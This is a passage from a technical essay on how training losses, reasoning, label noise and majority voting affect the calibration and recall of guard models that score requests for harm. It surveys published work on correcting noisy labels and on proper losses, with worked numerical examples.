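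The model with the Brier term also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, so Damani and colleagues tested whether the analysis alone explained the gain. Prompting the other model to write one only reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The model with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip its analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### A guard model with scores of 0 and 1

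Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and some developers train them on right-or-wrong rewards. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared one of these, GuardReasoner-VL, with a new guard, ResponseGuard, which also reads both images and text. ResponseGuard outputs a probability of harm directly. For GuardReasoner-VL, Na used the probability the model assigns to "harmful" when it reaches the verdict.

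ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3 per cent, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5 per cent. Na describes ResponseGuard's training loss only as a binary objective, but one would expect a strictly proper loss to produce such a low error. The reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1 in 99.8 per cent of cases.

Such scores are a problem for a developer who can tolerate few false alarms. Na found that when the reasoning guard could flag at most 1 per cent of harmless inputs, it kept only about 10 per cent of its recall, the share of harmful inputs that it flags. Na gives no matching figure for ResponseGuard.

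Recall can fall sharply when many inputs have the same score. Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 800 of 1,000 harmful inputs and to 50 of 1,000 harmless ones. Blocking every input with a score of 1 would cause 50 false alarms, but the budget allows only ten. Blocking a random fifth of these inputs would meet the budget on average, but it would catch only about 160 harmful ones, reducing recall from 80 to 16 per cent.

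Recall at a fixed budget depends only on the order of the scores, so extreme scores don't reduce it if they keep inputs in the right order. For example, the formula with the penalty β moves scores towards 0 and 1 but still ranks inputs in the order of their η. The order is lost when many scores round to the same value, or when the guard's mistakes get scores as extreme as its correct verdicts.

### Did the rewards cause the extreme scores?

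The training of GuardReasoner-VL seems at first to fit the theory. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe two stages in *GuardReasoner-VL*. In the first, they gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o the correct labels of about 123,000 examples and had it write reasoning that led to them, then trained the guard to reproduce the reasoning and the verdict, using cross-entropy on the text. In the second, they used reinforcement learning. The guard earned half a point for a correct verdict on the request and half a point for a correct verdict on the response, and mistakes lowered the reward less after longer reasoning. Liu and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing in the reward kept the verdict probabilities away from 0 and 1.

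Their choice of examples for the second stage also distorts the label probabilities. They ran the first-stage guard four times on each example and kept those it got wrong every time. Suppose this guard always classifies requests like the running example as harmless. The copies labelled harmless then drop out, and every remaining copy is labelled harmful. The probability of a harmful label in the second stage is therefore 1 instead of 0.3, and even a strictly proper loss would train the guard to estimate the wrong probability.

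But the first stage could produce extreme scores even without the second. The score at the verdict is the probability of "harmful" given the request and the guard's reasoning. In the training data the reasoning always led to the label, so anyone who reads the reasoning can predict the label almost with certainty. A score near 0 or 1 then minimises the average cross-entropy. Suppose an ideal first-stage guard writes reasoning that supports "harmful" on three out of ten attempts at the running request. It would score the request about 1 on those attempts and about 0 on the others, and each score would be right given the reasoning. To recover the 0.3, a developer would have to sample the reasoning many times and average the scores.

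In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) offer good evidence for this explanation, because they tested models with and without written reasoning. At a 1 per cent budget, QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model used as a guard without further training, had a recall of 16.8 per cent with reasoning and 30.6 per cent without. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a difference in training can't explain the gap. A Llama model fine-tuned for guarding had a recall of 13.8 per cent with reasoning and 40.0 per cent without, although reasoning improved its overall accuracy.

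They also measured how the score changes while a model writes. For one safe request, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9 to 99 per cent during the reasoning. The average over many false alarms also rose, but this is weaker evidence, because scores tend to rise in cases selected for ending with a high score.

The same problem appears outside guard models. Damani and colleagues used the probability of the answer's words as a confidence score and got an ECE of 0.36. They explain that the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of the words that follow.

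A guard can also have poor recall without being trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested a text-only reasoning guard trained on written reasoning and then on preferences between better and worse outputs. At a 1 per cent budget, its recall was 10.1 per cent, compared with 44.8 per cent for a much smaller classifier trained with cross-entropy on the labels alone.

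Conditioning on the reasoning only partly explains why GuardReasoner-VL's scores are near 0 or 1. If a guard sampled the verdict "harmful" with probability η, two verdicts on the running request would differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. In general, two verdicts would differ with probability 2η(1 − η), which is never smaller than the probability of the less likely label. ResponseGuard's error rates were 15.3 per cent on text and 20.1 per cent on images, so if its probabilities are about right, such a guard's verdicts would differ at least that often. But when Na resampled GuardReasoner-VL's reasoning, pairs of verdicts differed on only 2.5 per cent of text inputs and 7.8 per cent of images. Averaging many samples from GuardReasoner-VL would therefore still leave most of its scores near 0 or 1.

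Right-or-wrong rewards would produce this result, but they may not be the cause. A low sampling temperature also makes verdicts agree more often. The text-only guard, which was trained without such rewards, was nearly as stable, and resampling changed its majority verdict on about 5 per cent of inputs. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of written reasoning than for that of the rewards. Averaging GuardReasoner-VL's verdicts over many samples before and after the second stage of training could separate the two effects.

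A developer who wants to keep the written reasoning could average the score with one from a run without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues found that this generally matched or beat the better of the two modes at detecting unsupported answers. Asking the guard to state its confidence worked less well. With reasoning, QwQ-32B's stated confidences gave an average recall of 15.5 per cent at the 1 per cent budget, and zero on several datasets. The model used only a small set of numbers, so many inputs were tied. A Brier reward could make stated confidences better calibrated, but ties would remain a problem at a strict budget unless the model also learned to use more distinct values.

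## What mislabelled training data does to the score

So far, each training label has been the verdict that a reviewer reached. But reviewers skim long requests and click wrong buttons, so the recorded label can differ from the verdict the same person would give after a careful reading. Let η be the probability that the careful verdict is "harmful", and η̃ (eta tilde) the probability that the recorded label is. If a "harmful" verdict turns into a "harmless" label with probability a, and a "harmless" verdict turns into a "harmful" label with probability b, then

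η̃ = (1 − a)η + b(1 − η) = (1 − a − b)η + b.

A strictly proper loss still has its minimum at the probability of the label in the training data, which is now η̃. Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.02. The running request, with η = 0.3, then scores 0.68 × 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.224. More data won't move the score towards 0.3, because 22.4 per cent of the recorded labels really are "harmful". A request that every careful reviewer would call harmful scores 0.7, and one that none would scores 0.02. (Label smoothing has the same effect, with a = b = α/2.)

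### What survives when the error rates are constant

A developer who knows a and b can convert her threshold with the same formula. A threshold of 0.5 on η becomes (1 − a + b)/2, which is 0.36 here, and a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.156. If she leaves the threshold on the score at 0.5, she blocks only requests with η above 0.71.

The order of the requests doesn't change as long as a + b is below 1, because η̃ then rises with η. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, work out what this means for the AUC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. Let m be the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong plus the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong. Then

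AUC on the recorded labels = (1 − m) · (AUC on the correct labels) + m/2.

Even a small b can make m large when harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests are clearly harmful and the rest are clearly harmless. Reviewers correctly mark 700 of the harmful requests as harmful but also mark 1,980 of the harmless ones, so almost three quarters of the "harmful" labels are mistakes and m is 0.74. On these labels, a perfect guard model has an AUC of 0.63, and a model with a true AUC of 0.9 has an AUC of 0.60. The perfect model still scores higher, but the gap is only a quarter of its true size, and a small test set could easily hide it.

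The same formula holds for the balanced error, the average of the error rates on harmful and harmless examples. A developer can minimise it without knowing a or b by blocking every request that scores above the share of "harmful" labels in the training data (0.027 in this example). Menon and colleagues present strong evidence that balanced error is essentially the only measure of classification error that is immune to arbitrary label corruption in this way. The ordinary error rate is also immune when a and b are equal, because mislabelling then leaves its threshold at 0.5.

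Label noise still slows learning. When Menon and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of one class's labels and 40 per cent of the other's in a standard collection of emails, the AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.951. On handwritten digits, it fell only from 0.991 to 0.988.

### When the error rate depends on the request

Reviewers miss some harmful requests more often than others. If the error rates for request x are a(x) and b(x), the formula for η̃ still holds at each request, but the scores can rank requests in a different order than η does. Suppose a second request has η = 0.6 but uses slang that most reviewers don't know, so a(x) is 0.8. With b still at 0.02, it scores 0.128, below the running request's 0.224, although it is twice as likely to be harmful.

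The scores alone are also not enough to recover η. A score of 0.224 could come from η = 0.3 with the error rates above, or from η = 0.224 with no label errors. Correcting the loss would require the error rates for each input, as *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) makes explicit.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, ask which further assumptions would help. If errors at each request are equally likely in both directions, with a rate f(x) below one half, η̃ is above 0.5 exactly when η is. No other threshold survives, because η is above t exactly when

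η̃ > t + f(x)(1 − 2t).

Suppose a guard model should flag a request when the probability that it is harmful is above 0.2. The right score threshold is then 0.2 for requests whose training labels have no errors, but 0.38 for requests where harmful and harmless labels are each wrong 30% of the time. Equal error rates leave a threshold of 0.5 unchanged, but most guard models need a different threshold, so this doesn't help them much.

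To show that the ranking is preserved, Menon and colleagues assume that both error rates are highest for requests with η near one half and fall as η approaches 0 or 1, and that a(x) − b(x) never rises with η. These assumptions are plausible when reviewers make mistakes on hard cases, but much less plausible when someone has disguised a request, because reviewers can be confident and wrong about it.

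Under this assumption, a learner can fit a linear score together with an increasing curve of any shape, and the curve accounts for the wrong labels. Menon and colleagues tested this on handwritten sixes and sevens, with most of the wrong labels on digits that were hard to tell apart. With 45 per cent of the labels wrong, the method classified 81 per cent of test digits correctly, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary least squares with a small penalty. With 16 per cent wrong, both classified about 99 per cent correctly.

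### Correcting the loss

If the rates are constant and known, the simplest correction is to train as usual and then solve the formula for η, which gives (q − b)/(1 − a − b) for a score of q. The correction can also go into the loss. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the loss L with

[(1 − b)·L(s, 1) − a·L(s, 0)] / (1 − a − b) for a recorded "harmful"

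[(1 − a)·L(s, 0) − b·L(s, 1)] / (1 − a − b) for a recorded "harmless".

With the rates above, the two corrected losses are 1.44·L(s, 1) − 0.44·L(s, 0) and 1.03·L(s, 0) − 0.03·L(s, 1). An example that a careful reviewer would call "harmful" gets the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. In the average, the L(s, 0) terms cancel, leaving L(s, 1). The corrected loss on recorded labels therefore has the same expected value as the original loss on correct labels, whatever scores the model gives.

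For cross-entropy, this amounts to training on soft labels of 1.44 and −0.03 in place of 1 and 0. These average 0.3 over the running request's recorded labels, as they should. But the loss on a single example labelled 1.44 falls without limit as its score approaches 1, so a network that can memorise individual examples can keep lowering its training loss this way. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected logistic and squared losses remain convex in the unbounded score, which makes them practical for linear models. The corrected hinge loss generally isn't convex.

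Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend this method to any number of classes. They call it backward correction, because it reverses the noise with the inverse of a matrix of error rates. Their alternative, forward correction, applies the noise to the model's output. The model computes q, the developer converts it to

q̃ = (1 − a − b)q + b,

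and cross-entropy compares q̃ with the recorded label. The expected loss is smallest when q̃ = η̃, and therefore when q = η. This loss never goes below zero. The guarantee is weaker, however, because only the minimiser matches that of the clean loss, so a model that can't reach the minimiser may settle on a different compromise.

Forward correction doesn't stop a network from memorising wrong labels either. Noisy labels put a lower bound on the expected loss, and *Label Noise* (2023) proposes a remedy based on this bound. For the request in the running example, no score can bring the expected cross-entropy on recorded labels below 0.53. A training loss below the bound is a sign that the network is fitting the mistakes, so the method limits how low the loss can go during training.

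Natarajan and colleagues also offer a cruder method for developers who only need to decide whether η exceeds 0.5. It weights the loss by 0.64 on recorded "harmful" labels and by 0.36 on "harmless" ones, which moves the noisy threshold of 0.36 back to 0.5. The running request then scores 0.34, so the weighted score isn't an estimate of η. The method's advantage is that the developer has to choose only one number, which she can tune on held-out data.

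### Where the error rates come from

Most of these methods need the rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes as their practical bottleneck. One way to estimate the rates is from the highest and lowest scores. If some requests are certainly harmful and others certainly harmless, the highest score is 1 − a and the lowest is b, so scores that run from 0.02 to 0.7 imply a = 0.3 and b = 0.02. Menon and colleagues recommended this in 2015, and Patrini and colleagues use the same idea with many classes.

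The method fails if there are no requests whose true label is certain. If the most harmful request has η = 0.9, the highest score is 0.632, the estimate of a is 0.368, and the corrected score for the running request is 0.33. The method also fails if the model is overconfident. If a network that has memorised some labels gives one request a score of 0.95, the estimate of a is only 0.05. To limit the effect of such outliers, Menon and colleagues suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the lowest and highest scores, and Patrini and colleagues used the 97th percentile in most of their experiments.

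A developer can instead have experts relabel a random sample, but the sample must be large when harm is rare. Of the 100,000 requests above, 97,320 have a "harmless" label and only 300 of those are harmful, so an auditor would read about 320 of them to find one miss. A random sample would need about 10,000 requests to include 100 harmful ones, and the estimate of a would still have a standard error of almost 0.05.

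The next table shows the corrected scores when the true rates are a = 0.3 and b = 0.02 but the developer assumes others.

| Assumed rates | η = 0.01 | η = 0.3 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.027 | 0.224 | 0.70 |
| a = 0.3, b = 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.300 | 1.00 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.232 | 0.77 |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.352 | 1.17 |
| a = 0.3, b = 0 | 0.038 | 0.320 | 1.00 |
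| a = 0.3, b = 0.05 | −0.036 | 0.268 | 1.00 |

An error in *a* multiplies all the scores by the same factor. An error in *b* matters most for requests that are probably harmless, which make up most of a guard model's traffic. If *b* is 0.02, ignoring it almost quadruples the score of a request with η = 0.01. Where the table has a value below 0 or above 1, forward correction would stop at 0 or 1, and backward-corrected cross-entropy would have no minimum.

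### How well the corrections work in networks

Patrini and colleagues flipped training labels in several datasets and measured accuracy on clean test labels. In the film review dataset, they flipped 40 per cent of the labels for one sentiment and 5 per cent for the other. In the image datasets, they changed 60 per cent of the labels in the affected classes to the label of a similar class.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, no flips | Cross-entropy | Forward, known rates | Forward, estimated rates |
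|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.7% | 58.1% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 97.9% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 87.8% | 57.6% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 68.5% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

The results in the second column can occur even when cross-entropy works correctly. Five of the ten digits had most of their labels changed, so a network that estimated the recorded labels perfectly would misclassify those five and be right about half the time, as this one was. For the film reviews, part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the threshold. A score of 0.5 on the recorded labels corresponds to η = 0.82, and moving the threshold to 0.325 might have recovered some of the accuracy without changing the training loss.

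Forward correction recovered most of the lost accuracy when the mislabelling rates were known, and nearly all of it on two datasets. When the rates were estimated, the gains were smaller, and they vanished with 100 classes. Patrini and colleagues also say that estimating the rates is the bottleneck.

Real labelling mistakes are less regular than these flips. On a million photographs of clothing with naturally noisy labels, plain cross-entropy reached 68.9 per cent accuracy, backward correction 69.1 and forward correction 69.8. The error rates used in the corrections were estimated from images that had both a noisy and a clean label. The same network trained on only 50,000 clean labels reached 75.2 per cent, which is the more useful comparison for a developer with a limited budget. Training with forward correction on the million noisy labels and then on the 50,000 clean ones gave 80.4 per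 cent, but the second stage wasn't repeated after plain cross-entropy, so it isn't clear how much the correction contributed.

### Losses that equal flipping can't move

Some losses need no correction when both error rates are the same. A margin loss φ is symmetric if φ(v) + φ(−v) is a constant K for every score v. Its expected value is then

ηφ(v) + (1 − η)(K − φ(v)) = (2η − 1)φ(v) + (1 − η)K.

If reviewers flip labels at the same rate ρ below one half in both directions, 2η − 1 becomes (1 − 2ρ)(2η − 1). The part of the loss that depends on v shrinks by the same factor at every request, so the best model stays the same, even among models that can't fit each request separately. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry showed in 2015 that a symmetric loss is sufficient for this robustness. They also showed that when flip rates vary between requests, the model trained on noisy labels has a loss on clean labels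 at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times the lowest that its class of models can reach, where ρ is now the highest rate. If ρ is 0.3, this factor is 2.5.

The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^v), is symmetric. It is absolute error applied to a sigmoid score, so the right-or-wrong rewards described earlier have the same robustness to equal flipping. They also have the same drawback, which is that the best v is the same for every η below one half, because φ(v) enters the expected loss only through (2η − 1)φ(v). Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, discuss this inability to recover η as the negative result about symmetric losses.

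No loss can avoid the trade-off without some knowledge of the error rates. With ρ = 0.2, the request in the running example (η = 0.3) has a recorded label probability of 0.38. A request with η = 0.38 and no labelling errors has the same distribution of recorded labels. Any loss that gives η = 0.3 and η = 0.38 different scores on clean data must therefore change the example request's score when the labels contain errors.

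Equal rates are also a strong assumption for harmful content, because reviewers probably miss harmful examples more often than they label harmless ones "harmful". With a = 0.3 and b = 0.02, a symmetric loss favours "harmful" only when η is above 0.71. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that a developer can remove this bias by averaging the loss separately over the recorded "harmful" and "harmless" examples and giving the two averages equal weight. A symmetric loss then has the same minimiser as on clean labels, even when the rates differ. The resulting classifier minimises the balanced error, which may not be the error the developer cares about. For other losses, the noise adds terms that depend on the scores.

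Symmetric losses can be hard to train. A convex symmetric loss must be a straight line, because φ(v) = K − φ(−v) makes it concave as well, and a non-constant straight line goes below zero. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) introduced the unhinged loss, 1 − v, which is the hinge loss without the floor at zero. Patrini and colleagues found that in deep networks the unhinged loss had no usable minimum and the sigmoid loss stopped improving too early, so they had to normalise the outputs to use either. Even with normalised outputs, the sigmoid loss reached only 66.6 per cent accuracy on the ten-class photographs when 20 per cent of labels were changed, spread evenly over the wrong classes. Cross-entropy reached 83.7 per cent and the unhinged loss 84.1 per cent.

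Charoenphakdee and colleagues report the opposite in their experiments, where symmetric losses did significantly better than many others, but they measured balanced error and AUC. A flexible model has little to gain in ordinary accuracy from a symmetric loss. When labels in both classes are flipped at the same rate, η̃ is above one half exactly when η is, so cross-entropy already gets the decision right.

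### Why noise can defeat convex losses

In a restricted model trained with cross-entropy, mislabelled data can make the classifier choose the wrong class, as well as distort its scores. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, studied boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules by reducing a convex loss. They proved that for any such method and any noise rate above zero, there is a dataset that the method learns well from clean labels but can't classify with more than 50 per cent accuracy when the labels are noisy. Stopping early or limiting the size of the weights doesn't help.

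A small dataset of the same kind shows the mechanism. Each request has two features, and its score is w₁ times the first plus w₂ times the second. The harmful requests are A = (1, 0), B = (0.01, 5) and two copies of C = (0.01, −1). Each has a harmless counterpart with the signs reversed, so adding a constant to the score wouldn't help. The weights (1, 0) classify all eight requests correctly.

On clean labels, the logistic loss keeps falling as w₁ grows, until even 0.01·w₁ is a confident score. If 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, the best score for A becomes log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, instead of infinity. This keeps w₁ from growing much beyond 1.39, so the first feature adds only about 0.014 to the scores of B and C. The model therefore has to use the second feature for them, and B affects that feature's weight more than the two copies of C do because its value is larger. The best weights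 are about (1.44, 0.137), which give C a score of −0.12. These weights misclassify both copies of C and their harmless counterparts, so accuracy is 50 per cent.

A model that could score each request separately would give A, B and C 1.39 each and make no mistakes. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue on these grounds that Long and Servedio's result comes from using linear separators, not from the loss or the algorithm. The result is therefore less alarming for guard models built on large networks than Long and Servedio's title suggests, but it still applies to a linear classifier trained on a fixed network's features.

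The theorem does not apply to the unhinged loss, because that loss has no lower limit. But robustness to noise only means that training gives the same answer with noisy labels as with clean ones. On this dataset, with a limit on the size of the weights, the unhinged loss makes the weights proportional to (1.03, 3), the sum of the harmful requests, so it gets C wrong with or without noise.

### Improper losses that undo a known distortion

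A strictly proper loss reproduces whatever distortion the labels contain, so a developer might deliberately choose an improper one whose own distortion cancels it. Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2021), in *Being Properly Improper*, call a loss twist-proper if it can turn the distorted probability back into the clean one. Their example extends the α-loss. If the model gives probability p to the recorded label, the basic α-loss is

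α/(α − 1) · (1 − p^((α−1)/α)).

This loss approaches cross-entropy as α approaches 1, and 1 − p, the symmetric absolute error, as α grows without limit. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero shows that the best score's odds equal the odds of η̃ raised to the power α. When labels in both classes are flipped with probability ρ = 0.2, the request in the running example has η̃ = 0.38, and setting α = 1.73 brings the score back to 0.3.

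But the right α depends on the request. A request with η = 0.01 has η̃ = 0.206 and needs α = 3.41; with α = 1.73, it would score 0.088 instead of 0.01. A single α can therefore reduce the distortion but not remove it for every request, and choosing α for each request requires the same knowledge as correcting the loss. Sypherd and colleagues report that their loss did better than cross-entropy on several kinds of distorted data.

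### When disagreement is not an error

All these methods assume there is a correct label distribution to recover. If the developer wants to know what share of reviewers would object to a request, the 0.3 is the answer, and correcting it would destroy that information. If she wants her policy team's verdict instead, a crowd worker who disagrees with the team has made an error, even if he read the request carefully. The rates a and b then measure how often the crowd disagrees with the team.

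The rate of disagreement doesn't show whether reviewers hold different views or are careless. Two reviewers who record their views perfectly differ on the running request with probability 2η(1 − η), or 0.42. Two careless reviewers with a = 0.3 differ just as often on a request that both would call harmful after a careful reading. The developer can distinguish the cases by showing the same reviewers the same request again after some time. Reviewers with settled views will repeat their verdicts, while each careless reviewer will contradict their first verdict 42 per cent of the time.

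Many developers collect several verdicts on each example and keep only the majority verdict. If three independent reviewers each say "harmful" with probability η, the majority says "harmful" with probability 3η² − 2η³, and the score then estimates that probability instead of η.

| η | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.163 |
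| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 |

Voting helps correct slips on clear cases. If every careful reviewer would call a request harmful and a = 0.3, one label is right 70 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent. On a contested request, voting also removes real disagreement. A developer who wants to block at η = 0.2 has to lower her threshold to 0.104 for three reviewers and 0.058 for five. Mislabelling and voting can both lower the recorded probability. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.02, the running request's recorded probability is 0.224, and a majority of three reduces it to 0.128. Keeping all the verdicts, or their average as a soft label, avoids the distortion from voting and requires no further reviewing.

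### Labels written by a language model

When a language model labels the training data, the score estimates the probability that the model labels a request "harmful". If the model always gives the same request the same label, that probability is 0 or 1. It might always label the request in the running example "harmless". An ideal classifier trained on its labels would then score that request 0, even though three of the ten reviewers consider it harmful.

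The errors of such a labeller depend heavily on the request, so corrections that assume constant a and b don't fit them. Taking the majority of several labels from the same model doesn't help either, because it repeats its mistakes. If it labels every harmful request in some dialect as harmless, a(x) is 1 for requests in that dialect, and no loss can recover η for them from the labels.

A test set labelled by the same model hides the problem, because when the classifier repeats that model's mistakes, its answers are counted as correct. The developer needs human labels for a random sample from each language and topic, enough to estimate a and b separately for each. Where a + b is close to 1, she should replace the model's labels, because dividing by 1 − a − b would mostly magnify chance errors.

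## Why a trained network can miss the statistic

A strictly proper loss makes η(x) the best score for each request, but training may not find that score. The model may be unable to represent it, the training set may be too small, or the optimiser may stop too early. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which scores are miscalibrated even with unlimited data, correct labels and perfect optimisation.

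### A proper loss with miscalibrated scores

Suppose half of all requests are harmful and a classifier receives only one number, x, for each. Among harmless requests, x is uniform between −3 and 1, and among harmful ones it is uniform between −1 and 3. The label probability is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

Logistic regression passes wx + b through a sigmoid to get the score q. Minimising cross-entropy gives b = 0 and w ≈ 1.45.

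| x | Label probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

Half of the requests that score 0.79 are harmful, while all of those that score 0.83 are. With narrow bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.12.

The partial derivatives of the expected loss with respect to b and w are the averages of q − y and (q − y)x, where y is the label, so both averages are zero at the minimum. Calibration is a much stronger condition because it requires the average of q − y to be zero among the inputs that receive each score. Here the scores are too high when x is between 0 and 1 and too low when x is above 1, and these errors cancel in the averages.

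A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and logistic regression can produce it by setting w to 0. But the constant score's cross-entropy is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the fitted model and 0.35 for the true label probabilities, so training moves away from a calibrated model to reach a lower loss. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that minimising a proper loss over a restricted family finds the member closest to the true probabilities, under a distance that depends on the loss; that member need not be calibrated.

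### When no re-mapping helps

The developer can repair the fitted scores without using x again. If they replace scores below 0.19 with 0, scores above 0.81 with 1 and all others with 0.5, the cross-entropy falls to 0.35, the lowest possible value.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated if and only if no re-mapping of its scores lowers a strictly proper loss. A re-mapping gives all requests with the same score v the same new score. If a fraction v of those requests are harmful, no other score has a lower expected loss for the group. If the fraction is different, replacing v with that fraction lowers the loss.

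This condition allows requests with the same score to have different values of η. So a model that scores every request 0.3 was calibrated in the earlier example, where half the requests have η = 0.1 and half have η = 0.5. The next table compares that model, which gives every request the base rate (the overall share of harmful requests), with two others.

| Model | Score at η = 0.1 | Score at η = 0.5 | ECE | Brier loss |
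|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Base rate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Scores 0.1 too high | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The last model is miscalibrated, but its scores are closer to η than the base rate is, and subtracting 0.1 from them makes them equal to η. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits a proper loss into calibration error, which the best re-mapping of the scores can remove, and refinement error, which is the rest. The last model has a calibration error of 0.01 and a refinement error of 0.17, while the base rate has 0 and 0.21.

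### Small calibration errors

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, and networks can't easily compute re-mappings that jump. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only smooth re-mappings, which change a score q to q + h(q). The result must stay between 0 and 1, and h must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that h(u) and h(v) never differ by more than u and v do. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in squared error that such a re-mapping can achieve:

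pGap = E[(y − q)²] − min E[(y − q − h(q))²],

where E is the average over requests and labels and the minimum is over all allowed h. The smooth calibration error is

smCE = max E[(y − q)·h(q)],

where the maximum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions h with values between −1 and 1. Their main theorem for squared error is

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2·smCE.

The proof is short. Expanding the square shows that adding h(q) to the score reduces the loss by

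2·E[(y − q)·h(q)] − E[h(q)²].

The first term is at most 2·smCE and the second can only lower the total, which proves the upper bound. The lower bound comes from adding smCE·h(q) to the score, where h is the function that attains smCE. Since h² is at most 1, the loss falls by at least 2·smCE² − smCE² = smCE². If this moves a score outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end lowers the loss further. For example, if every request has η = 0.3 and a score of 0.4, smCE is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01.

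The smooth error avoids a problem with ECE, which can change a lot when scores change slightly. Suppose half of all requests are certainly harmless and score 0.49, while the rest are certainly harmful and score 0.51. With a separate bin for each score, ECE is 0.49, but it drops to zero if both scores change by 0.01 to become 0.5. The smooth error of the original scores is about 0.005, because they are close to calibrated ones.

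A small smooth error does not protect a developer who uses a sharp threshold, however. If the harmless requests score 0.51 and the harmful ones 0.49, smCE is still about 0.005, but blocking everything above 0.5 gets every decision wrong, and swapping the two scores would get every decision right. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that such failures are possible however small the smooth error is. The paper also proves a guarantee for all bounded proper losses if the developer adds a little random noise to the scores before using them, but the guarantee only compares the model with alternatives whose scores also have noise added.

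For cross-entropy, Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar theorem about re-mappings of the unbounded score before the sigmoid. In the logistic regression example, one allowed re-mapping sets unbounded scores between −1 and 1 to zero and doubles the slope outside that range. Applying it reduces the cross-entropy from 0.42 to 0.38. Logistic regression can't learn this re-mapping because its unbounded score must be a straight line in x.

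### Why large networks are often calibrated

A neural network can compute a smooth re-mapping of its scores with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if such a re-mapping would noticeably reduce the loss on new data, a well-trained network would probably have learned it already, or its developers would have added a layer. They say this argument is a heuristic, not a proof.

They prove a version for an idealised training method that minimises squared error plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. The set of available models must include every smooth re-mapping of each model in it, and a re-mapping may add at most 1 to the complexity. If a re-mapping of the final model lowered the squared error by more than λ, the re-mapped model would have a lower total, which contradicts the final model being the minimum. Hence pGap is at most λ, and the smooth calibration error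 (smCE) is at most √λ, which is 0.01 when λ = 0.0001.

*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) extends this result to finite training sets and a standard penalty on the squared size of the model. On the training data, smCE is at most the square root of λ plus the amount by which the optimiser missed the minimum. The bound for new data adds terms that grow with the model's flexibility and shrink with the number of examples.

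Fujisawa and Futami also show that the assumption about re-mappings often fails. They studied kernel models, which score an input by comparing it with the training examples. With the Laplace kernel, a common way of making the comparison, the assumption holds when inputs have one feature but not when they have several. With the Gaussian kernel, it fails in both cases. They still prove a guarantee for these models, but it improves more slowly as the amount of data grows. So the 2023 argument is plausible for deep networks, but we can't assume it holds just because a model is quite flexible.

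### Repeated passes over a small dataset

Calibration depends on the loss on new requests, but training reduces the loss on the training set. The two losses are almost the same when a network sees each example in a huge dataset once, but after many passes over a small dataset, the training loss can keep falling while the loss on new requests rises.

Suppose the training set contains one copy of the running request, labelled "harmless". A network that can memorise this label keeps lowering the score.

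| Score | Cross-entropy on the training label | Expected cross-entropy on a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

All three scores are on the correct side of one half, so a developer who checks only the accuracy won't notice the problem.

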